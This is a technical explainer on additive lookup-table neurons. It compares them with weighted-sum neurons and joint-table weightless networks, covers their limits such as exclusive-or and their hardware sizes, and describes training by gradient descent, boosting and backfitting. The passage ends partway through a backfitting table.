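# Additive lookup-table neurons: reading how a network responds to each input from its learned tables

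## Neurons, weights and lookup tables

An artificial neuron calculates one output number from several input numbers. A neural network consists of many such neurons, usually arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. An ordinary neuron, called a weighted-sum neuron, holds one learned number for each input. An additive lookup-table neuron, or table neuron for short, instead holds a small learned table for each input. It looks up one number in each table and outputs their sum. A reader can see how the neuron responds to an input by printing that input's table.

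"Additive lookup-table neuron" describes a structure that several fields share, but it is not an established term. Statisticians study the structure as the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up functions that each take one input. Machine-learning researchers study it in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), layered networks with a learned one-input function on every connection. Hardware engineers build it into chips as stored tables. Most of the evidence about table neurons comes from work under those other names.

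### The weighted-sum neuron

A weighted-sum neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight, then adds the products and a learned bias to get a score. It then applies an output function, which most textbooks call the activation function, to the score. Training adjusts the weights but not the output function, as MIT Technology Review's *A new way to build neural networks could make AI more understandable* explains.

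With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the arithmetic is:

score = 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 + 1 = −1

If the neuron is used to answer a yes-or-no question, its score is the log-odds of "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts the score into the probability of "yes", here about 0.27.

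For a neuron on its own, the weight of 0.5 fully describes how the first input affects the score, because each extra unit adds 0.5 whether the input goes from 2 to 3 or from 90 to 91. The effect on the probability depends on the starting score. Adding 0.5 to a score of −1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.38, while adding it to a score of 3 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.97. People who read such models therefore usually work with the score.

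A single weight also limits a neuron to a straight-line response to that input, so a weighted-sum neuron that takes in body temperature cannot give high scores to both fever and hypothermia and low scores to the temperatures between them.

### Tables, bins and entries

A table neuron replaces each weight with a table. Each table divides the range of one input into intervals, called bins, and holds one learned number, called an entry, for each bin.

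*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) gives a scorecard for the risk of hospital admission with heart failure, derived from the UK Biobank health study. Its age table adds 0.0 for people under 50, 0.3 from 50 to 60, 0.9 from 60 to 70, and 1.6 from 70 upwards. No single weight could produce these uneven steps of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Being male adds 0.4 and smoking adds 1.1. A left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) below 50% adds 1.9. A 64-year-old man who smokes and has a normal ejection fraction therefore scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.0 = 2.4 from these four tables. The scorecard has two more tables, and the entries in one of them fall and then rise again. The scale is the logarithm of the hazard, so the 1.1 for smoking multiplies the hazard by e^1.1, or about three.

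How a value finds its entry is easiest to follow in working software. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* documents the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a program that trains additive models and stores them as tables. The demonstration model has two inputs, a country and a number, and only three training examples: Peru with 7.0, Fiji with 8.0 and Peru with 9.0, for which the correct outputs are 450, 550 and 350. Training produced a bias of 450 and these two tables:

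| Input | Value received | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Country | missing | 0.00 |
| Country | Fiji | 84.55 |
| Country | Peru | −42.28 |
| Country | any other | 0.00 |
| Number | missing | 0.00 |
| Number | below 7.5 | 42.28 |
| Number | 7.5 up to 8.5 | 15.45 |
| Number | 8.5 and above | −57.72 |
| Number | not a number | 0.00 |

For Fiji and 8.0, the model computes 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. A continuous value goes into the bin whose limits enclose it, and a value exactly on a cut, such as 7.5, goes into the upper bin. Each category has its own bin. Missing values also have their own bin, and so do categories that never appeared in training, such as Brazil in this model. The three training examples had no missing values, so the entries for missing values stayed at zero. When the training data include missing values, those entries can take values like any others.

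*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the usual way to choose the cuts between bins. Before training, the program divides each continuous input into bins that hold about the same number of examples, for instance by quantiles, and it doesn't change the cuts afterwards. Georgantas and Richiardi also let the user set the cuts, which makes sense where a profession already has standard classes, as medicine does for body mass index.

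On a chip, the precision of the numbers determines the bins. *KANELÉ* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2025) rounds each input to evenly spaced levels. A four-bit input needs 16 entries, one for each possible value, and every further bit doubles the table. *KANELÉ* also clips values outside a set range to its edge. The outermost bins of an EBM have a similar effect because they extend to infinity. In both designs, an input far beyond the training data still returns an entry, with no sign that the input is unusual.

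### Why one weight in a network tells so little

Reading an input's weight shows how a single neuron responds to that input. This doesn't work for a network with hidden units (neurons between the inputs and the output), because each input reaches the output along many routes.

A small network with one input x and two hidden units shows this. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, score), which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero. The first unit computes max(0, x) and the second computes max(0, x − 1). The network's output is the first minus twice the second. This output is flat while x is below 0, rises until x reaches 1, and then falls, even though both weights on x equal 1.

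If the second unit also takes an input z, it computes max(0, x + z − 1). The output still peaks at x = 1 when z is 0, but it never rises when z is 1, so no single curve describes the response to x. The part of a response to one input that depends on the value of another is called an interaction, and no sum of per-input tables can reproduce it.

Even the size of a hidden unit's weight is partly arbitrary. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the weight changes that leave a network's outputs unchanged. In the example above, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten would leave every output the same. With the tanh output function, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can flip together. Two hidden units can also be swapped, along with their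 weights.

These difficulties are greater in large networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that in standard, dense networks each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many distinct functions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

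Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight in a language model has a describable role. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote short rules to identify those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. In Pythia-70m, a small dense model, 12% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text used to write it, but only 0.4% had one that passed reliably on ten fresh samples.

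A dense model trained on simple children's-style stories reached 1.5%, and a model of the same architecture with about 98% of its weights forced to zero reached 9.6%. A similarly sparse model for Python code reached 15%. All of these models are small. Most weights failed the test, even though it requires knowing only *when* a weight matters, which is less than knowing how the output responds as an input changes.

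### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

Analysts often explain an opaque network after training. They may fit a simpler model to its behaviour and read that instead, as LIME, a widely used method, does in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. Table neurons instead restrict the form of the model before training, so that its own parameters can serve as the explanation. The graphs that InterpretML draws for an EBM show the same numbers that the program looks up when it makes a prediction. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues likewise say that the graphs of their additive networks describe the computation exactly.

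In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque one. A simpler stand-in must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user may not know where. Even a stand-in that predicts well can mislead users about how the original works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in can use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it.

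The argument establishes that there will be errors but not how large they are, and sometimes they can be made small. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trained dense networks to predict Californian house prices with a penalty on interactions. A mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by 0.008, from about 0.37. When interactions are that weak, a plot of the network's response to one input is close to accurate, whereas in an ordinary dense network the plot would change with the values of the other inputs. So a network can be nearly readable without tables, though only the table neuron's form guarantees that it is readable.

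A table neuron's tables explain exactly how it responds to its inputs, but such an explanation has limits. Agarwal and colleagues note that an additive model is interpretable only if its inputs are, and a table for an input that nobody understands explains very little. An explanation can also describe the model correctly but the world poorly. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish between checking whether a model's predictions match what happens and checking whether an explanation matches the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes. Their paper is about opaque models, but they hold that this gap remains even when the explanation is perfect, so the same limit applies to table neurons.

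Di Cecco recounts a well-known case in which an additive model of pneumonia patients contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule described the model correctly, but it reflected how hospitals triaged patients with asthma. A doctor who took it for a fact about the disease could have harmed patients.

### Where sums of one-input functions come from

People were adding up table entries by hand before neural networks existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces points-based scorecards back at least to Burgess's 1928 work in criminal justice. One medical scorecard it reproduces gives 2 points for a body mass index of 30 or more and another 2 for 40 or more, which makes a lookup table with the entries 0, 2 and 4. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) collects statements from medicine, criminal justice and finance in which practitioners accept some loss of precision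 in return for small numbers that staff can add up and explain without a computer.

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani generalized the idea in the 1980s with the GAM, in which the score is a bias plus one function of each input. Logistic regression is the special case where every function is a straight line. Early GAMs mostly used smooth curves. Later versions built each function from many small decision trees, which produce steps that can follow sudden jumps in the data. A function made of steps is a table, and *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that presented the EBM software, states that each function acts as a lookup table. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with small neural networks, one for each input, and called the result a neural additive model.

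A group led by researchers at MIT introduced KANs in their present form in 2024, although the basic elements date from the 1990s. A KAN applies a learned one-input function on each connection, and each node adds up the results. Di Cecco points out that a KAN with one layer and no further output function is exactly a GAM. Further layers make it harder to read. Hoang and colleagues turned trained KANs into tables by computing each function's value for every input the chip could receive. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) puts the number of tables at up to one for each input-output pair, so a layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs may need 5,000.

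A network can use lookup tables without having this structure. Many of the hardware designs that Hoang and colleagues compare with their own use joint tables, which take several inputs together and hold an entry for every combination of values. Six inputs of four bits each need 96 entries in separate tables but nearly 17 million in one joint table, which is too many for anyone to read off what one input does. *Deep Lookup Network* (2025) uses tables to save computation, by looking up the response to a weight and an incoming value together rather than multiplying them.

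## What an additive lookup-table neuron can and cannot compute

A table neuron with d inputs, x₁ to x_d, computes its score as follows:

score = b + T₁[bin₁(x₁)] + T₂[bin₂(x₂)] + … + T_d[bin_d(x_d)]

Here b is the bias, bin₁ finds the bin that contains the first input's value, and the table T₁ holds one entry per bin. The neuron then applies its output function to the score. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* gives the same formula in statistical notation as g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j), where β₀ is the bias, each f_j acts as a table, and g is the inverse of the output function. For a yes-or-no question, E[y] is the probability of "yes" and g converts it into log-odds.

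### A neuron for age and temperature

Consider a made-up neuron that estimates whether a patient is seriously ill. Its bias is −1.0, and it has two tables:

| Input | Bin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50 | −0.6 |
| Age | 50 to 70 | +0.1 |
| Age | over 70 | +0.7 |
| Temperature (°C) | below 36 | +0.8 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36 to 37.5 | −0.4 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.5 to 39 | +0.2 |
| Temperature (°C) | above 39 | +0.9 |

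For a 75-year-old with a temperature of 35.5 °C, the score is −1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.5. The logistic function converts this into a probability of 0.62. The seven entries and the bias produce scores for twelve kinds of patient:

| Age | Below 36 °C | 36 to 37.5 °C | 37.5 to 39 °C | Above 39 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| 50 to 70 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Over 70 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

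A fall from normal temperature to below 36 °C adds 1.2 to the score at every age, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting score.

The neuron can't distinguish between values in the same bin. It gives the same score at 36.1 °C and 37.4 °C, yet the score jumps by 1.2 between 36.1 °C and 35.9 °C. Narrower bins would allow smaller jumps, but each bin would contain fewer training examples.

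### How tables relate to weights

A weighted-sum neuron with binned inputs is a special case of a table neuron, in which each table's entries lie on a straight line when plotted against the input's values. For example, if an input can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and has a weight of 0.5, its table contains 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If an input has only two possible values, its two entries always lie on a straight line, so a table can do no more than a weight.

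A table neuron is also a weighted-sum neuron with recoded inputs. A one-hot code replaces each input with one new input per bin, which is 1 if the bin contains the value and 0 otherwise. The 75-year-old at 35.5 °C becomes 0, 0, 1 for age and 1, 0, 0, 0 for temperature. A weighted-sum neuron that uses the seven table entries as its weights on these inputs, with the same bias, produces the same score as the table neuron.

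*Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) uses a different code, the thermometer code. It has one new input for each cut between bins, which equals 1 if the value has reached that cut. With this code, the weights are the steps between neighbouring table entries. In the example, the weights are +0.7 and +0.6 for age and −1.2, +0.6 and +0.7 for temperature, with a bias of −0.8. The 75-year-old has reached both age cuts and no temperature cut, so the score is again −0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.5.

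These six numbers produce all twelve scores, although the original neuron stores eight. Two of the eight are redundant because adding a constant to every entry in a table and subtracting it from the bias changes no score. Centring the tables before reading them removes this freedom.

### Why one weight cannot follow temperature

The temperature table is U-shaped, so a single weight can't reproduce it. The weight would have to lower the score by 1.2 as the temperature rises from 35.5 °C to 37 °C and then raise it by 1.3 from 37 °C to 39.5 °C.

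A straight-line fit would also mislead. If the four bins are treated as equally spaced, the least-squares line through the entries has the values 0.24, 0.33, 0.42 and 0.51. It is nearly flat, and it gives its lowest value to patients below 36 °C, who have the second-highest entry in the table.

A lookup-table neuron can produce a U-shaped response only if its table entries are free to go both up and down. The neurons in *Deep Lookup Network* add up looked-up responses, but all the neurons in a layer share one table, whose design makes the response only rise or only fall along each axis. This keeps training stable but rules out a U-shaped response to any single input.

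British hospitals use hand-made tables with this shape. *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a chart from the Royal College of Physicians, adds up points for vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. Its temperature table gives 3 points at 35.0 °C or below, 1 from 35.1 to 36.0, 0 from 36.1 to 38.0, 1 from 38.1 to 39.0, and 2 at 39.1 or above. Pulse and breathing rate also score points at both extremes.

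### The limit: opposite corners have equal sums

However freely training sets the entries, a table neuron's score can't contain an interaction. A short proof shows why. Hold all inputs fixed except two, and let c be the bias plus the entries for the fixed inputs. Choose two values, p and q, for the first free input and two values, r and s, for the second. The four combinations are the corners of a square, with these scores:

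- (p, r): c + T₁[p] + T₂[r]
- (q, s): c + T₁[q] + T₂[s]
- (p, s): c + T₁[p] + T₂[s]
- (q, r): c + T₁[q] + T₂[r]

The scores at (p, r) and (q, s) add up to 2c + T₁[p] + T₁[q] + T₂[r] + T₂[s], and so do the scores at (p, s) and (q, r), so the two pairs of opposite corners always have equal sums. In the example, for patients under 50 and over 70 with temperatures that are normal or below 36 °C, one pair gives −2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the other gives −0.8 − 0.7 = −1.5.

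This rules out exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a table neuron with an increasing output function gave higher outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0) than at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Because the function is increasing, the score at (0, 1) would have to exceed the score at (0, 0), and the score at (1, 0) would have to exceed the score at (1, 1). Adding these inequalities, the scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0) would have a larger sum than the scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the two sums are equal when scores are additive. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out a decreasing output function. Finer bins don't help, because the proof uses only four combinations of input values.

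Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, a table neuron with an increasing output function can compute all except exclusive-or and its opposite. For example, if both tables hold the entries 0 and 1 and the bias is 0, the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Answering "yes" only to scores above 1.5 gives "and", and lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives "or". When all four input combinations are equally common in the data, the best additive fit to exclusive-or has two flat tables, even though the two inputs together determine the answer.

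Milder interactions also break the rule of equal sums. The Royal College of Physicians' chart has a second oxygen scale for patients whose target blood oxygen saturation is 88–92%. On this scale, a saturation of 95% scores 0 points for a patient breathing ordinary air but 2 points for one receiving oxygen, who may be getting too much. A saturation of 90% scores 0 either way. One pair of opposite corners sums to 2 and the other to 0, so this part of the chart needs a joint table for saturation and oxygen supply.

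The hospital rules also include a condition that depends on more than the total. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), totals of 0–4 indicate low risk, 5–6 medium and 7 or more high, but a score of 3 on any single vital sign calls for an urgent ward response even if the total is low. One patient may reach a total of 3 from a single sign and another from three signs that score 1 each. Only the first meets the condition, but any output function applied to the total gives the same result for both.

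### What the output function can change

The output function partly determines which relationships a table neuron can represent. The product of two positive numbers isn't a sum of one-input functions. If each input can be 1 or 2, such a sum would make the total for (1, 1) and (2, 2) equal the total for (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the products add up to 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4. However, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a neuron with logarithms in its tables and an exponential output function can compute products, up to the precision of its bins. The heart-failure scorecard in the previous section combines its entries in the same way.

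An output function that rises and then falls can even produce exclusive-or. With the scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 from above, the function 1 − (score − 1)² returns 0, 1, 1 and 0. However, a reader can then no longer tell from one table whether an input raises or lowers the output. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 1, but this raises the output when the second input is 0 and lowers it when the second input is 1.

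In a KAN, an edge function in the next layer can act as this kind of output function. Hoang and colleagues use stacked layers to approximate products of inputs and report that combinations of simple curves do this well in practice.

Some tasks hardly need interactions between inputs. Hoang and colleagues also trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using a single KAN layer with 17 inputs and six outputs, equivalent to six table neurons that each add 17 one-input responses. With 8-bit precision, the controller earned an average reward of 2,762, against 1,676 for an ordinary network with two hidden layers and about five times as many parameters. The comparison covers only one task, with five training runs for each design, but it shows that a purely additive controller can handle a problem with many inputs.

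### Neurons with joint tables

A neuron with a joint table has no such limit. It joins the binary codes of all its inputs into one address and looks up a single entry. For two binary inputs, the addresses are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the entries 0, 1, 1 and 0 give exclusive-or. Nag, Bacellar and colleagues (2025) note in *LL-ViT* that a table with n binary inputs can represent any of 2^(2^n) functions. A six-input table has 64 entries and can represent about 18 quintillion functions.

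*Advances in Weightless Neural Systems* (França, De Gregorio and colleagues, 2014) traces such neurons to a pattern recogniser that Bledsoe and Browning introduced in 1959. Researchers call networks of these neurons "weightless" because they store table entries instead of weights. The best-known early design is WiSARD. As *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) explains, WiSARD has a separate group of joint tables for each class, and each table takes a small, pseudo-randomly chosen set of inputs. Training updates only the tables of the correct class. To classify a new image, WiSARD counts how many tables in each group respond and picks the class with the highest count. Each class's score is therefore a sum of joint tables, which allows interactions within each small set of inputs but not between sets.

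More recent designs differ in how they fill the tables. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (Guo, 2025) describes several built for reconfigurable chips. One of these, LogicNets, trains weighted-sum neurons with a few low-precision inputs each. After training, it computes each neuron's output for every combination of input values and stores the results in a joint table.

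*PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial before filling the table. For two inputs and degree 2, the polynomial includes the squares of the inputs and their product, so it can represent exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The table stays the same size because the inputs haven't changed. Andronic and Constantinides found that networks with polynomials reached the same accuracy with considerably fewer layers.

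Bacellar and colleagues train the table entries directly in their differentiable weightless networks. Training requires knowing how the output would change if an input bit changed, but a table has no slope. Their basic method compares the entry for the current address with the entry that flipping the bit would select. Their extended version uses every entry in the table and gives more weight to addresses closer to the current one.

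Designers can also combine joint tables with addition. In *LL-ViT*, joint tables replace part of an image-recognition network, and a final step computes each output by adding up a stored number for every joint table that returns 1. That final step is a table neuron with binary inputs, and each of its tables stores zero for an input of 0.

### How large the tables become

An additive neuron's storage grows in proportion to its number of inputs, while each new input multiplies the storage of a joint table. For six 2-bit inputs, an additive neuron needs 6 × 4 = 24 entries and a joint table needs 4⁶ = 4,096.

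Lou, Rademacher and colleagues (2024), in *PolyLUT-Add*, propose a design between the two. It divides the six inputs into two groups of three and gives each group a joint table with 4³ = 64 entries. Each table returns a three-bit number, and a third table with 64 entries adds the two numbers and applies the output function. The total is 192 entries. The general sizes, for d inputs of β bits each, are:

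| Neuron | Number of entries | Six 2-bit inputs | Twelve 2-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | d × 2^β | 24 | 48 |
| *PolyLUT-Add*, two groups | 2 × 2^(βd/2) + 2^(2(β+1)) | 192 | 8,256 |
| Joint | 2^(βd) | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

The figures for the additive neuron exclude its adder circuits, whereas the 192 entries for *PolyLUT-Add* include 64 that do the addition. Hoang and colleagues warn that neurons with many inputs need long chains of adders, which take up space and slow the chip.

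The size of joint tables forces designers to give each neuron very few inputs. PolyLUT's network for recognising handwritten digits receives 784 pixels, but each neuron takes only six inputs, chosen at random. Lou and colleagues found that, in this task, adding inputs helped more than letting the existing ones interact. With weighted sums inside the tables, the network recognised 93.8% of digits correctly. Polynomials of degree 2, which allow interactions, raised this to 95.4% without enlarging the tables. Keeping the weighted sums and adding a second group of six inputs to each neuron raised it to 96.5%, with about twice as many entries. A single joint table with ten inputs reached 96.1%, but it needed 256 times as many entries as the six-input table and no longer fitted on the chip.

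Lou, Wu and Leong (2025), in *SparseLUT*, kept the number of inputs small but selected the inputs during training. This improved accuracy on the same digits by up to 2.13 percentage points compared with selecting them at random, without requiring more hardware.

Comparisons between whole networks give mixed results. On a task classifying sprays of particles from a collider, the network of Hoang and colleagues reached 75.1% accuracy with 5,034 of the chip's built-in lookup circuits, while PolyLUT used 246,071 to reach 75.0%. On handwritten digits, a differentiable weightless network was smaller and more accurate than theirs, reaching 97.8% with 2,092 circuits against 96.3% with 3,809. Their network has several layers in both tasks, so it can represent interactions between inputs even though each neuron only adds.

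### What a joint table buys

A neuron's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is one measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of input combinations for which the neuron can produce every possible assignment of "yes" and "no". With two binary inputs, an additive neuron can produce all eight assignments for three of the four combinations, but it cannot produce all 16 for the full set because it cannot compute exclusive-or. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. A joint table can produce all 16, so its VC dimension is 4. For n binary inputs, the VC dimension is n + 1 for an additive or weighted-sum neuron and 2^n for a joint table, which gives 7 and 64 for six inputs.

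Inputs with more bins narrow the difference. Carneiro (2017) proved in *Theoretical Results on a Weightless Neural Classifier and Application to Computational Linguistics* that a WiSARD classifier whose score adds N tables with n address bits each has a VC dimension of exactly N(2^n − 1) + 1. Six tables with two bits each give a VC dimension of 19, and one table with twelve bits gives 4,096. The thermometer code gives the same 19 for an additive neuron, since six inputs with three cuts each need 18 weights and a bias.

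A large table doesn't guarantee this flexibility. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a LogicNets neuron has the same VC dimension as the weighted sum used to fill its table. With six two-bit inputs, that is only 7, even though the table has 4,096 entries. An additive neuron with 24 freely learned entries is more flexible. Only training the entries directly, as Bacellar and colleagues do, gives a joint table its full flexibility.

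A more flexible model also fits chance patterns in the training data more easily. Carneiro reproduces a bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. With a million training examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4 percentage points for a VC dimension of 19 and about 49 points for 4,096. The bound covers the worst case, and França and colleagues report that weightless classifiers generalise much better in practice than their VC dimension suggests. But Bacellar and colleagues found that even very small networks of joint tables sometimes memorise their training data perfectly.

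The number of training examples per entry partly explains this. If 10,000 examples spread evenly over six 2-bit inputs, each entry in an additive neuron draws on 2,500 of them, while each entry in a joint table draws on two or three. Real data are less even, so many joint entries receive no examples at all. Bacellar and colleagues counter this with a training penalty that pushes such entries towards the values of their neighbours. An additive neuron can instead combine entries learned from different examples. It can score a 75-year-old at 35.5 °C even if the training data contained no such patient, because it learned the age entry from other old patients and the temperature entry from other cold ones. The score is sound only if the effects of age and temperature are additive.

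### What a joint table costs a reader

In an additive neuron with six 2-bit inputs, four entries describe how the score responds to one input. In a joint table, that response can differ for every setting of the other five inputs, so describing it takes 4⁵ = 1,024 curves with four points each. Averaging them gives a single curve, but it might not match any of them. For the exclusive-or of two bits, one curve rises and the other falls, so the average is flat.

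Some joint tables can be described with fewer numbers than they have entries. The 4,096 entries of a LogicNets neuron with six inputs are computed from six weights and a bias, which a reader can inspect instead. A PolyLUT neuron of degree 2 with six inputs has 28 such numbers, including 15 for products of two different inputs. A table whose entries were trained directly may have no shorter description.

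França and colleagues describe another way to inspect joint tables. An extension of WiSARD stores how often training used each address and can turn these counts into a "mental image", a typical example of what the system has learned for a class. Such an image can show what a typical "1" looks like, but not how the score would change if one pixel changed.

Additive tables are also easier to remove. Hoang and colleagues remove unimportant tables from their networks one at a time, and each removal drops one term from a sum. In networks where the output of one joint table forms part of the address for the next, removing a table breaks the lookups that follow. A compromise is to keep the additive tables and add joint tables only for a few pairs of inputs that need them.

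## Learning the tables from data

The entries in the patient example above were made up. Developers set a real table neuron's entries from training data in four main ways. They can adjust the entries directly by gradient descent, build them up from many small decision trees (boosting), refit one whole table at a time (backfitting), or train smooth curves and convert them into tables. The choice affects how jagged the tables look and what they contain where data are scarce.

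### Gradient descent on the entries

Gradient descent changes each learned number slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. For a yes-or-no question, one step with one example works like this:

1. Select one entry per input and calculate the probability of "yes" as before.
2. Subtract this probability from the true label, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
3. Multiply the difference by the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and add the result to the bias and to each selected entry.

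The 75-year-old with a temperature of 35.5 °C had a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. Suppose this patient was seriously ill and the learning rate is 0.1. The difference between the correct answer, 1, and the probability is 0.38, so each selected entry and the bias rise by 0.038. The entry for ages over 70 goes from 0.7 to 0.738, the entry for temperatures below 36 °C goes from 0.8 to 0.838, and the bias goes from −1.0 to −0.962. The new score is 0.614, which gives a probability of 0.65. The other five entries stay the same because this patient's inputs didn't select them.

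An entry stops changing when the differences for all the examples in its bin cancel out. At that point, the neuron's average probability for the bin equals the share of "yes" cases in it. Nothing links an entry to its neighbours, so bins with few examples get noisy entries and the table can zigzag. An entry whose bin has no examples keeps its starting value. If training starts from random numbers, a reader can't tell such an entry from a learned one, so starting every entry at zero is safer.

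Interpolation combines neighbouring table entries to give values for inputs between them. If a table stores values for 36 °C and 37 °C, the neuron can compute the value for 36.3 °C as 70% of the first plus 30% of the second. Training then divides each update between the two entries in the same proportions. The table therefore describes connected straight lines instead of steps. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) credits Poluektov and Polar with using such functions in KANs.

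Recent work on training entries directly mostly concerns joint tables. *FPGN* (2026) trains tables with six binary inputs and 64 entries for reconfigurable chips. With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, each lookup selects a single entry, so training on that example would leave the other 63 unchanged. *FPGN* therefore allows values between 0 and 1 during training, which makes the output a weighted sum of all 64 entries, and gradually pushes the values back towards 0 and 1. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) also trains the entries of joint tables by gradient descent, to classify heart rhythms. The closest 2026 work on per-input tables trains a tiny network for each table and then converts the network into the table, so it is discussed with the smooth curves below.

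### Boosting with small decision trees

An EBM builds its tables from shallow decision trees. The simplest tree has one split, so it returns one value for inputs below a cut and another for inputs above it. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describe the procedure for predicting a number:

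1. Set the bias to the average of the correct outputs and all tables to zero.
2. Subtract the model's predictions from the correct outputs to get the residuals.
3. Fit a shallow tree to the residuals, using only the first input.
4. Multiply the tree's values by a small learning rate and add them to that input's table.
5. Recalculate the residuals, move on to the next input, and cycle through all the inputs many times.
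6. Centre each table, so that its average over the data is zero, and move the shift into the bias.

Suppose a tree for age splits at 70, and the average residual is −0.2 for younger patients and +0.5 for older ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tree lowers both entries for patients up to 70 by 0.02 and raises the entry for patients over 70 by 0.05. Bins on the same side of a cut get the same update, so a bin with few examples changes with its neighbours unless the data justify a cut between them. The finished table has flat stretches and sudden jumps. If training goes on too long, the trees also cut around small groups of unusual examples, which leaves narrow spikes.

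Averaging reduces these spikes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that an EBM's final tables are averages over several models, called outer bags, trained on different subsamples of the data. A spike that appears in only one bag shrinks, and a jump whose position varies slightly across bags becomes several smaller steps. Di Cecco points out that the spread between such models also provides an uncertainty band without extra training.

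An EBM trains on one input at a time, in turn, using a small learning rate so that the order of the inputs has little effect on the result. Di Cecco's program, TEAM, instead lets each one-split tree use whichever input reduces the error most, and relies on averaging to correct for these greedy choices. TEAM trains faster but gives less control over how much training each input receives. Adding trees also reduced the error on Californian house prices, where the mean squared error fell from about 0.48 with 100 trees per model to 0.338 with 1,000.

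*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) presents a variant that picks the input at random in each round and averages the trees instead of adding them. It also limits the values a tree can return, so no single tree can create a tall spike. Because each new tree fits only what the current average leaves unexplained, the average settles at about half the effect. If the effect is 1, the average stops changing at 0.5, where the unexplained part is also 0.5. The program therefore doubles the values in the tables at the end.

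### Backfitting

Backfitting is the classical way to fit a GAM. It recalculates a whole table at once, while boosting adds many small corrections. In its simplest form, for a neuron that predicts a number, it has these steps:

1. Set the bias to the average of the correct outputs and all tables to zero.
2. Choose an input. From each correct output, subtract the bias and the entries from all the *other* tables.
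3. Average what remains in each bin, make these averages the new entries, and centre the table.
4. Repeat this for the other inputs, and keep sweeping through them until the tables stop changing.

The repeated sweeps prevent double counting when inputs are correlated. Suppose the outcome is 2 when input A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. Input B has no effect of its own, but it equals A in 80% of cases, and each input is 1 half of the time. Fitting each table separately gives a gap of 2.0 between A's two entries and a gap of 1.2 between B's, so their sum exaggerates the effect. Backfitting, even if it starts with the wrong input, corrects this:

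| Sweep | Gap in B's table | Gap in A's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.91 |

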